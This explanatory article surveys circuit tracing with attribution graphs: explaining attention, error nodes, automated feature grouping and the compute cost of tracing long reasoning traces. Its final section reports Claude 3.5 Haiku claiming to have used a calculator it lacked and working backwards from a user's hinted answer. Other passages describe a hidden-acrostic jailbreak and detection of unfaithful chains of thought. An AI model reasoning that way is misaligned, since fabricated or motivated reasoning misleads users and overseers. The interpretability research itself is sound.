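Such a check can be coarse. In one addition problem, the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change when features were suppressed, but not what it would change to. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along others. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given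 92, but the model answered 91.

Many graphs are too uninformative to reach these checks. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight. The estimate is informal, with no fixed standard for what counts as satisfying, but they have the most experience with the method. Several limitations can make a graph uninformative, and the largest is that it does not explain attention.

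### Explaining where the model looked

Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" at the first mention of the name lead directly to features that promote "Sally" at the end. This shows that the model copied the name, but not why heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally", because the graph takes the attention pattern as given. The cause is probably an induction head, which would attend to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Older methods could reveal this in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method may be worse than those in this respect.

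The researchers had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, and the graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the question, but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. They found many prompts on which this gap made the graph essentially useless. Graphs of reasoning traces are likely to have the same gap, since a model that builds on an earlier result has to find that result among everything else it has written.

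Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of the gap. They start from the attention score, the product from which a head computes its shares of attention. It combines $x_q$, the residual stream at the position the head is working on (the query), with $x_k$, the stream at a position it might attend to (the key). Each stream is approximately a sum of active features, so the product splits into pairs:

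$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j\right)$$

Here $a$ is a feature's activation and $v$ is its direction, while $i$ indexes the query's features and $j$ indexes the key's. Bias and error terms account for the rest of the score. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and the head's matrices give their directions a product of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

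The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If 200 features are active at each position, one head has 40,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. If 400 are active, it has 160,000. The number of position pairs also grows with the square of the text's length.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge. In a transcoder graph, a signal can pass through a chain of heads between two features, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and computed edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge could involve a chain. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from $s$ to $t$ is then

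$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the share of attention the head gave to the source's position. The drawback is that the graph no longer treats MLPs as linear, so its edges may be harder to interpret or apply only to that particular prompt.

With this method, the researchers explained the "Aunt Sally" example in two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the title before the name, "Aunt", and copy it over, which activates features marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the attention calculation, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to do this in 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, probably because other heads compensated.

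For the multiple-choice question, some attention heads attend to features that represent a correct answer. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option could change the model's choice. But error nodes obscured most of what had activated the features.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku was tested on questions such as whether a banana is yellow, certain attention heads responded when the stated colour fitted the object, and others responded when it clashed. There was no clear sign that Haiku first recalled the object's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, again with no clear sign that the model had computed the sum first. A model may therefore be able to check a result without recomputing it, and a reader who sees "let me check that" in a trace cannot tell whether the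 model redid the calculation.

This still doesn't fully explain attention, because how much a position receives also depends on the scores of other positions. A head may attend to "Sally" because "Sally" scored highly or because something lowered the other scores, and researchers have to look for the second effect by hand. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by splitting the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components and attributing the score to those.

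### Replacing attention or making it sparse

Individual heads may also be the wrong units, since one behaviour can be spread over many of them. The graphs from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, use trained units called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) instead. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that Lorsa units and transcoders together recovered the induction circuit in a two-layer model, though the model was too limited to show much else.

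OpenMOSS calls its later versions for Qwen3-1.7B complete replacement models. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, their graphs list the most important single features behind each unit's attention as well as the feature pairs, which leaves much less to read. But replacing attention adds another source of error. Kamath and colleagues had tried a similar replacement and set it aside because error nodes dominated the results.

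Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave already trained models extra training that switches off as many attention links between tokens as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

$|A_l|$ is the number of links in use at layer $l$, CE is the model's prediction loss, and $\tau$ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22 per cent of its links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 0.44 per cent, and loss rose only slightly in both.

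On ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, accounting for 90 per cent of an edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than in the ordinary model. Working out which attention components carried the edges took several minutes per graph instead of several hours. The team did not build graphs for OLMo because training a cross-layer transcoder for it would have cost too much.

These savings are large, but they come from a model changed by extra training. A trace written by the original model may depend on links that this training removed, so the sparse model's graph is at best indirect evidence about that trace. The training sequences were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. It is unknown whether attention could stay this sparse in a model that has to use results from thousands of tokens earlier.

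### Error nodes and inactive features

Even with attention explained, error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, and it refused. They wanted to trace the refusal back to the words that caused it, but almost every node on those words was an error node, probably because the transcoder had seen little text like this in training.

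Error also varies across layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, in *Cross-Layer TopK*. When every layer had the same number of active features, the transcoder failed to reconstruct more than 40 per cent of the variation in MLP output in layers 15 to 19, but under 4 per cent in the last layer. The intermediate steps a researcher most wants to see may well be in those middle layers.

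One way to train a transcoder is to fix the total number of active features per token and let training determine how they are divided among the layers. With 360 active features, this left 27.1 per cent of the variation unexplained on average, compared with 32.2 per cent for the standard recipe, which used 452 active features. The resulting graphs also had higher replacement and graph completeness scores. But the transcoder still missed more than a quarter of the variation, even though a quarter of its training data was reasoning text.

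Graphs also leave out inactive features, which are sometimes the ones a researcher needs to explain. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

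### Grouping features by hand

The features that do appear in a graph are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because different features promoted "during" in different contexts. This is called feature splitting, and it gets worse as transcoders grow. Adding features reduces the reconstruction error but makes the graph harder to read. A related problem occurs when a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, which can leave, for example, a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

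Researchers group features into supernodes according to their role on the prompt. In the graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Completing the acronym only requires knowing that the word begins with D, so the three form one supernode. To choose a group, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature, the tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph. Ideally, the features in a group excite one another and affect later nodes in the same direction.

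Grouping features into supernodes is partly subjective. One supernode for Michael Jordan included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because it was also active on his name. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

Individual labels can also be wrong. Labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because a researcher can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Before making these plots, the team made many mistakes labelling features from ordinary text examples. They thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9. They expect to make more such mistakes on subjects like refusal, where no complete plot is possible.

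Patel and colleagues estimate that annotating a graph by hand takes one to two researcher-hours. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, estimate about two hours for an experienced reader. If only a quarter of graphs give satisfying insight and the others take as long to read, getting one useful graph takes four to eight hours. Three projects in 2026 tried to automate the work.

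### ADAG

Researchers often judge a neuron by the text immediately around the places where it is active. *ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, instead describes each neuron by what activated it and what it did to the output:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial n}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = n\, \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$, and $z_j$ is the logit of a possible next token $j$. The pipeline then works as follows:

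1. Compare every pair of neurons on both measures and combine the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either similarity is low. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects.
2. Sort the neurons into supernodes with a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Have a language model write several descriptions of each supernode.
4. Have another model predict the supernode's attributions from each description, and keep the description with the best predictions.

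Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas graph. Predictions of what activated a group correlated with the true values about equally well using the automatic descriptions (0.77) and the expert's (0.78). For a group's effect on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The automatic scores are for the best of 20 attempts, so the comparison somewhat favours the language model.

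In a more practical test, an impatient user told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that they had five pills left over and couldn't remember which to take next. The model gave harmful advice in 28 per cent of its replies. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 supernodes, one of which it labelled a safety redirect. Switching off that supernode's 13 neurons raised the harmful share to 88 per cent. Doubling the activity of another supernode, which responded to the user's complaint about "ridiculous" advice, raised it to 90 per cent. Both changes also made incoherent replies more common, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the model.

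A person still has to choose the number of supernodes. Arora and colleagues used 64 for questions about capitals and 20 for the pills, and a different number would produce different groups.

### Annotation by a language model

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and revised the result. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with around 585.

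The automatic groups of features, or supernodes, were compared with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67 per cent of the time for human supernodes and 81 per cent for automatic ones of similar size. When the task was to recognise texts that activate a supernode, accuracy was 82 per cent for both kinds. These tests show that the supernodes are coherent, but a coherent supernode may still be the wrong one for explaining the traced model's output.

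The pipeline's grouping step ignores each feature's layer and position, and the edges between features. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. The labels showed that a feature concerned numbers, for instance, but not what the feature did with them.

Cheap annotation makes it possible to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. At $0.05 each, this would cost about $50, while annotating them by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Another language model selected ten for people to read, and two proved interesting. In one, the sentence was about a highway that follows "the North", and Gemma-2 2B continued it with "Fork". Many active features concerned rivers, although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Nobody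 checked the 990 graphs that the selecting model rejected, so it is unclear how many interesting ones it missed.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo group features with fixed rules and use a language model only to write test prompts. For the Dallas question, the model writes four or five sentences of similar form, including one about the capital of Texas and one about a major city in the state. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" is labelled "Texas", and one that peaks on words like "is" just before "Austin" is labelled "say Austin". Because the labels follow from explicit thresholds, a researcher can see why a feature got its label and correct it. Processing one question takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single Nvidia L4 GPU.

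To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another. They let attention respond freely, which makes this a harder test than one with frozen attention. With Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as starting points, the automatic groups redirected the model to "Austin" in 40 cases and the human groups in 38. Random features matched for number and layer never did. (The human labels covered only the Dallas side of each swap, since nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.) Results on other subjects varied widely:

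| Question | Pairs tested | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% |
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% |

These figures are for the best result on each pair, after trying up to seven combinations of features and searching for a suitable strength. Random features did far worse with the same search over strengths, so the groups do carry information. But a researcher who had to choose one combination and one strength in advance would get fewer successes. The low score for paintings could be due to the groups, the graphs or the transcoder, and telling which would require human labels for comparison.

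The rules also came from people. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot circuits and did not measure how much the results depend on them. The method also needs a hand-written list of 87 English function words and did not transfer cleanly to French.

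## How the cost grows with the length of the trace

The attribution graph for one token covers all the text before it. That text is about ten tokens long in the Dallas sentence, but it can be thousands of tokens long near the end of a reasoning trace, and each token adds nodes, edges and backward passes. The compute needed for a single graph therefore grows faster than the text, and each token in the trace is another output to explain with its own graph.

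The estimates below are calculated from the published method, not measured. They cover only building the graphs, and leave out the one-time training of transcoders and the hours people spend on labels.

### Nodes, edges and memory

Ameisen and colleagues put the number of active features at around a hundred per token. A text of $T$ tokens then has

$$N = 100\,T$$

feature nodes. An edge can run from one feature to another only if the source is in an earlier layer and at the same or an earlier position. For an ordered pair of features picked at random, each condition holds about half the time, so about a quarter of all pairs can have an edge:

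$$E \approx \frac{N^2}{4} = 2{,}500\,T^2$$

Storing the strength of an edge takes two bytes in the 16-bit number format that several tracing projects use.

| Tokens | Feature nodes | Edges | Memory for the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^4$ | $2.5 \times 10^7$ | 50 MB |
| 1,000 | $10^5$ | $2.5 \times 10^9$ | 5 GB |
| 10,000 | $10^6$ | $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ | 500 GB |

Ten times as much text means ten times as many nodes but a hundred times as many edges. An H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold the edges for 1,000 tokens alongside a small model. For 10,000 tokens, the edges alone would fill more than six of these GPUs.

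These figures are low estimates. A square table with a row and a column for every node needs four times the memory, because it also includes the impossible edges. Error nodes add one more source in every layer at every token, which means about 30 per cent more edges in a 30-layer model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder had 235 active features per token, which would multiply the number of edges by 5.5.

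The formula gives about 277,000 nodes and 38 GB of edges for DeepSeek-R1's average trace of 2,773 tokens. For the 80,300 tokens that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged on hard mathematical problems, it gives 8 million nodes and 32 TB of edges.

### Longer backward passes

Every feature node needs one backward pass to find its incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe the cost of a graph as linear in the number of active features, and add that the backward passes account for most of it. That is correct for a given prompt. But a longer text also makes each pass longer, because the gradient has to travel through more positions. The total work is roughly

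$$W(T) \approx 100\,T\left(\alpha T + \beta T^2\right)$$

where $100\,T$ is the number of passes and the bracket is the cost of one pass. The constant $\alpha$ covers the work at each position, mainly multiplying by the attention heads' OV matrices. The constant $\beta$ covers the work for each pair of positions, since attention can connect any position to any earlier one.

In short texts the first term dominates, so the work grows with the square of the length. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 takes 100 times as many passes, each 100 times as long, for 10,000 times the work in total. In longer texts attention dominates, and the work grows with the cube of the length.

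The crossover comes earlier than in ordinary training, where MLPs account for much of the computation at each position. Tracing treats MLP outputs as constants, so its backward passes skip the MLPs. By a rough count of multiplications, the crossover for a model about the size of Gemma-2 2B comes at several thousand tokens, which is within the length of many reasoning traces.

A program can avoid some of this work. A pass that starts from a feature at token 500 in layer 10 doesn't need to process later tokens or higher layers. On average, skipping them would leave about half the positions and half the layers, but the computation would still scale the same way with the length of the trace.

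### What a cap on nodes saves

The usual solution is to expand only the most influential nodes. The table shows the effect of circuit-tracer's default cap of 7,500 nodes, with 256 backward passes per batch.

| Tokens | Share of nodes expanded | Batches without the cap | Batches with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 40 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 391 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.75% | 3,907 | 30 |

At 100 tokens the cap saves only a quarter of the passes, but at 10,000 it saves more than 99 per cent. It also limits memory, because the expanded nodes can have at most $7{,}500 \times 10^6$ incoming edges in total, which take up 15 GB instead of 500 GB. Each pass still needs more computation as the trace gets longer, so with the cap the computation for one graph grows in proportion to the trace's length, and with the square of the length once attention accounts for most of the computation.

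A limit of 7,500 nodes covers a smaller share of the graph as the trace grows. Hanna and Ameisen, who used this limit, considered the remaining nodes unlikely to be important, but they were studying single sentences and couplets, where 7,500 nodes are a large part of the total. At 10,000 tokens the method keeps only 1 node in 133. It selects nodes using early estimates of influence, which can miss some of the important ones.

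A small share of the nodes may be enough. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that in their pruned graphs, important nodes often appeared in all layers at the last token but usually only in the lower layers at earlier tokens. The model seemed to retrieve information from earlier text in its lower layers and then do most of the relevant computation at the last token. If that also holds for long traces, the number of important nodes may grow much more slowly than the text. But the observation comes from short prompts, and a token that depends on a long derivation might well need a larger number of nodes.

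### A separate graph for every token

So far the estimates are for explaining one output. Suppose a researcher wants to explain every token of a trace and builds a separate graph for each. The graph for token $t$ needs $100\,t$ passes, so the whole trace needs

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} 100\,t \approx 50\,T^2$$

Building a graph for every token in a 10,000-token trace takes 5 billion passes, compared with 1 million for the last token's graph alone. Each pass also gets longer as the trace grows, so the total work grows with at least the cube of the trace's length.

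Most of these passes would recompute the same edges. The formula for an edge between two features doesn't involve the output token. The model also works from left to right, so later tokens cannot change the attention shares, normalisation factors or error terms at earlier positions. An edge between two features at tokens 40 and 90 is the same whether the researcher is explaining token 100 or token 9,000.

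One set of passes over the complete trace therefore gives the feature-to-feature edges for all the graphs. Each output token then needs passes only from its own output nodes, and circuit-tracer uses at most ten of these per token. These passes add no more than 10 per cent.

| Tokens in the trace | Separate full graphs | Separate graphs with the cap | One shared full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 \times 10^5$ passes | $4.7 \times 10^5$ | $10^4$ |
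| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^7$ | $7.2 \times 10^6$ | $10^5$ |
| 10,000 | $5 \times 10^9$ | $7.5 \times 10^7$ | $10^6$ |

The last two columns show that explaining every token takes far fewer passes with one complete shared graph than with a series of capped ones. At 10,000 tokens, the capped series takes 75 times as many passes. The cap is worthwhile when a researcher wants to explain only a few tokens. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues builds one graph at a time, so calling it once per token would require the larger number of passes.

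The shared graph needs the full 500 GB of storage. A compromise would be to expand nodes only when an output needs them, save the resulting edges, and reuse them for later outputs. The saving would depend on how much the graphs overlap. Neighbouring tokens probably share many influential nodes, while tokens from different stages of a solution may share few.

Influence and pruning must be recomputed for each output, but they take little computation by comparison if the software uses the graph's structure. Inverting a general matrix with a million rows takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations, but an attribution graph has no loops, so a single sweep from the output back to the input gives every node's influence on that output, with about one multiplication per edge. For the last token of a 10,000-token trace, that is $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds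 if it can read the edges fast enough.

### Measured running times

Published running times vary from seconds to most of an hour per graph. According to Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, users can get a graph of their own prompt a few seconds after clicking a button. Neuronpedia offers this for small models, and the prompts people type are usually short.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapted circuit-tracer to Gemma-3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. At the slower end, a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, with the usual cap of 7,500 nodes.

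The question was simple, but the image could add many active features. The model turns each image into 256 tokens, and the team's transcoders allow 48 active features in each of 34 layers. An image can therefore have up to 1,632 active features per token, or about 418,000 in total, as many as a text of nearly 4,200 tokens would have at 100 features per token. The cap covered less than 2 per cent of that total.

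To see what the features meant, Yang and colleagues also had to search a collection of images and texts for examples that activated them. For a graph with about 1,000 features, this search took 20 H100 hours, 60 times as long as building the graph. Language-model tools usually do this search in advance for all features, so the time for a single graph doesn't include it.

Arora and colleagues report that ADAG, their system for tracing and describing neurons, traced 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B in about 6 hours on four GPUs. This is about 9 seconds of GPU time per problem, compared with 1,200 seconds for the image question, even though Llama is twice the size of the Gemma model.

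These timings don't show that tracing neurons is inherently more than a hundred times faster than tracing features. The addition problems were only a few tokens long, had no image, and were similar enough to run in batches of four on each GPU. ADAG also computes edges only among the highest-scoring neurons, so most neurons never need a pass of their own. Either method might be faster on the other's task, but nobody has published a comparison of the two on the same task.

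Some of the speed came from better programming that left the method unchanged. Arora and colleagues rewrote an earlier version of their own tracer. They replaced a general-purpose library with simpler code, removed points where the GPU had to wait, combined separate backward passes, and spread the examples over several GPUs.

The number of expanded nodes does not predict tracing time well when the models differ. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to image generators with a limit of only 1,000 nodes. Each graph took an average of 23 minutes for one model and 46 for another on an A100, an older GPU than the H100. The slower model took about 17 times as long per allowed node as Yang and colleagues needed.

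None of these studies varies only the length of the input, which a test of the formulas would require. The closest evidence comes from *Tokengeist* (2026), which identifies the earlier parts of a conversation with an AI agent that led to a later one, but doesn't look for circuits. Its median running times were 16.2 and 52.4 seconds, but the worst cases took 207 and 817 seconds. The paper attributes the spread to the length of the conversation and the size of the graph connecting its parts. This suggests that a few long inputs can take up much of a budget, but the paper doesn't separate the two causes, so it doesn't show how fast running time grows with length.

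Extrapolating from the image question, which had roughly 270 input tokens, gives crude estimates of the GPU time these formulas imply. If the time per pass grows in proportion to length, a capped graph for the last token of a 10,000-token trace would take about 12 H100 hours. A complete shared graph, at 100 features per token, would take about 1,600 hours, and separate capped graphs for all 10,000 tokens would take about 60,000 hours.

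These numbers could easily be several times too high or too low. Short inputs often leave a GPU partly idle, which would make the real times lower, but attention would already dominate the computation at 10,000 tokens, which would make them higher. The ranking of the three options is more reliable than the hour estimates because it depends mainly on the number of passes.

### Limits in practice

Researchers have mostly avoided long inputs. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that they had not scaled their method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. An average DeepSeek-R1 trace has ten times as many tokens, and each would need its own explanation. Even on short texts, Ameisen and colleagues evaluated only 260 graphs, because generating them took a lot of compute.

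Projects that use the open-source tools set similar limits. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs of a small Gemma-2 model to predict whether the model's code is correct. It caps each graph at 8,192 feature nodes and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters (around 140 tokens of ordinary English), so it can't show whether its results hold for longer programs.

Yang and colleagues went well past the limit of a hundred tokens by accepting a graph that covered only a small share of the nodes. Lindsey and colleagues describe the limit as partly an engineering problem and partly a fundamental one, because long prompts can produce more complicated graphs with more steps.

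### The crux-token problem

Explaining only the important tokens would avoid most of these costs, but it requires knowing which tokens those are. Models often reason over sentences or paragraphs, and in many cases it isn't clear which token is the crux. Lindsey and colleagues list this problem first among the cases where their method fails to provide insight.

The Dallas sentence has an obvious crux because the whole task is to name one city. A written calculation can have one too, and in a short trace about a cosine, Lindsey and colleagues could trace the digit on which the rest of the answer depended. The crux of a decision to abandon a proof is harder to find. The model may write "Wait" when it changes course, but the reason could be an error it detected two sentences earlier or a growing mismatch between several results. A graph for "Wait" might show only that features for hesitation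 were active.

One of the team's case studies shows how hard the choice can be, even in a short response. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make one. The model spelled out the word, began to give instructions, and refused only in the next sentence. The researchers wanted to know why it hadn't refused at once.

The researchers built separate graphs for each token of "make a bomb" and for the comma after it. These graphs showed simple circuits that repeated the request, but they didn't explain the missing refusal. The researchers found a likely reason by inspecting activity on an earlier token, the word "BOMB". Features for the idea of making a bomb were not active there, which suggested that the model had not yet combined the word with the request. When they activated one of these features at that point, Haiku could refuse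 immediately.

The decisive position was earlier than the traced tokens, and the feature that mattered had stayed inactive. The later choice was also spread over several words. After the comma, the model had about a 5 per cent chance of turning to a refusal. After the next word, about 30 per cent of continuations still avoided giving specific instructions. One word later, the model almost always continued to the end of the clause or sentence. No single graph would have captured all of this, even though the response was only a few sentences long.

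Building graphs until one is informative is an impractical way to find the crux of a long trace. Even if one graph in four were informative, as on the short prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, finding one at 10,000 tokens would take about 50 H100 hours by the extrapolation above, and that graph might still explain an unimportant word.

### What better engineering can remove

Better software could make the graph much less demanding to compute and store. The backward passes for different nodes are independent, so they can run on many GPUs at once. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the GPU hours. Shared edges reduce both.

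Storage could shrink further if the program kept only the 100 strongest inputs to each node and discarded the rest once the pass was over. A 10,000-token trace would then have 100 million edges instead of 250 billion. At six bytes each, four to identify the source and two for the strength, they would fit in 600 MB. But many weak edges can add up to a strong influence, so the program would have to record how much it had discarded.

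Another way to reduce the computation is to explain less of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) covers only the difference between a reasoning model and its base model. Small sets of features, called adapters, represent this difference, and the base model's MLPs remain in place. One set averages only 1.4 active features. Even if that average is for each layer, a 30-layer model would have about 42 active features per token instead of the 100 in the table, and about 80 per cent fewer edges.

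The paper uses these adapters to build a graph for a "Wait" in a mathematical solution. Features that promote hesitation words contribute most to that "Wait". Much of their activation comes directly from the token embeddings, with the base model's MLPs computing the intermediate steps. This keeps the graph small, but it omits most of the computation, so it can show what training for reasoning added but not how the model solved the problem.

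Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method loses some information at every step and that the errors compound over long chains of internal reasoning. If features account for 80 per cent of the influence at each step, they account for only 11 per cent after ten steps. At 95 per cent per step, they would account for 60 per cent. Faster computation doesn't reduce this loss, so reaching 95 per cent would require better transcoders. Explaining why the model attended to particular tokens would require additional computation that grows with the square of the trace's length.

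The size of the explanation is the hardest limit to remove. Pruning usually reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. At those rates, the shared graph of a 10,000-token trace would still have 100,000 nodes and 500 million edges after pruning. A person who spent ten seconds on each node would need about 280 hours to look at every node once, without following any edges.

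Some of that size comes from repetition. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar inputs and outputs. They also found that a large share of each graph was routine, such as features that only indicate that a text is about numbers. A good summary could describe such features once for the whole trace, but it would still have to include the steps that differ from one sentence to the next, and a long solution to a hard problem may have hundreds of those.

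## Tracing selected parts of a long reasoning trace

Researchers who want circuit-level evidence about a long reasoning trace usually choose a few tokens or steps and build graphs only for those. They can then join the graphs into one account of how the model reached its answer, or compare them, for example to see whether the graphs for wrong steps differ from those for right ones.

At circuit-tracer's default cap, tracing selected tokens in separate graphs takes fewer backward passes than building one complete graph shared by all tokens only if a researcher traces fewer than about one token in 75. In DeepSeek-R1's average trace, which has 2,773 tokens in 124 sentences, that is about 37 tokens. Tracing one token per sentence would take about 930,000 passes, while the shared graph would take about 277,000. Separate graphs do need less memory than the shared graph and leave people less to read.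 Labelling a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so labelling five takes five to ten hours, while labelling 124 could take 248.

### Choosing the tokens

Tracing the final answer is the simplest choice, but if the model is only repeating a result from earlier in the trace, the graph mainly shows copying.

Tracing the end of each step covers the whole trace, and a program can find where each step ends. However, a graph rooted at a step's last token explains what the model predicts next, which may be a line break or the first word of the next step. After "5 + 9 = 14", such a graph may include features for the sum if the model is still using it. To explain why the model wrote "14", a researcher has to root the graph at the equals sign. One graph per step can also miss a decision the model made halfway through a long sentence.

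A third option is to trace the tokens where the model was undecided. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

$p_j$ is the probability the model gave to token $j$. The entropy is 0.10 if the model gave one token 98 per cent and another 2 per cent, and 0.69 if it gave each 50 per cent. High entropy can mark the point where a model chose between two methods, but it can also mark a choice between synonyms such as "so" and "thus". A token with low entropy may still determine the answer, because a model can give nearly all the probability to a wrong sum.

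Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to separate important choices from matters of wording. In each sentence, they discard the tokens with the lowest entropy. They replace each remaining token with an alternative and have the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. The token's necessity score is

$$N = \lambda\left(1 - \cos(g(r), g(r'))\right) + (1 - \lambda)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$$

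where $r$ is the original sentence, $r'$ is the rewritten one, and $g$ turns a sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. The first term measures how much the meaning changed. The second measures how much the model's predictions after the sentence changed, from $p$ to $p'$. After rescaling necessity and entropy to run from 0 to 1, they rank the tokens by

$$I = N(1 + \beta H)$$

With $\beta$ set to 0.5, entropy can raise a token's score by at most half. A token with a necessity of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.2 scores 0.88, while one with a necessity of 0.5 and the maximum entropy scores 0.75. A token scores zero if changing it has no effect, however uncertain the model was.

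Both signals helped. In detecting unfaithful traces, accuracy averaged 75.5 per cent over four datasets with the full ranking, 69.0 per cent with necessity alone and 65.5 per cent with entropy alone. But because the method filters by entropy first, it may never test a mistake that the model wrote with confidence.

Testing replacements also takes computation. If half the tokens in a 22-token sentence pass the filter and the model rewrites an average of 11 tokens for each, testing the sentence takes about 120 forward passes. Testing all 124 sentences of the average DeepSeek-R1 trace would take about 15,000, more than five times as many as the model needed to write the trace.

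### Three short traces from Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Anthropic team that traced the Dallas sentence chose by hand which tokens to trace. In 2025, it used attribution graphs to check three short written calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that only one reflected how the model had reached its result.

In the faithful example, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning suggested.

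The next problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the team concluded that Haiku had probably guessed. They could not be certain because their method misses some of the model's activity. Haiku might, for instance, have favoured certain digits because cosines of random angles are often close to 1 or −1.

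In the last example, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5, so Haiku had worked backwards from the hint.

Interventions supported this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the team changed the number in the hint, Haiku consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, changing the hint did not change the answer, though Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself.

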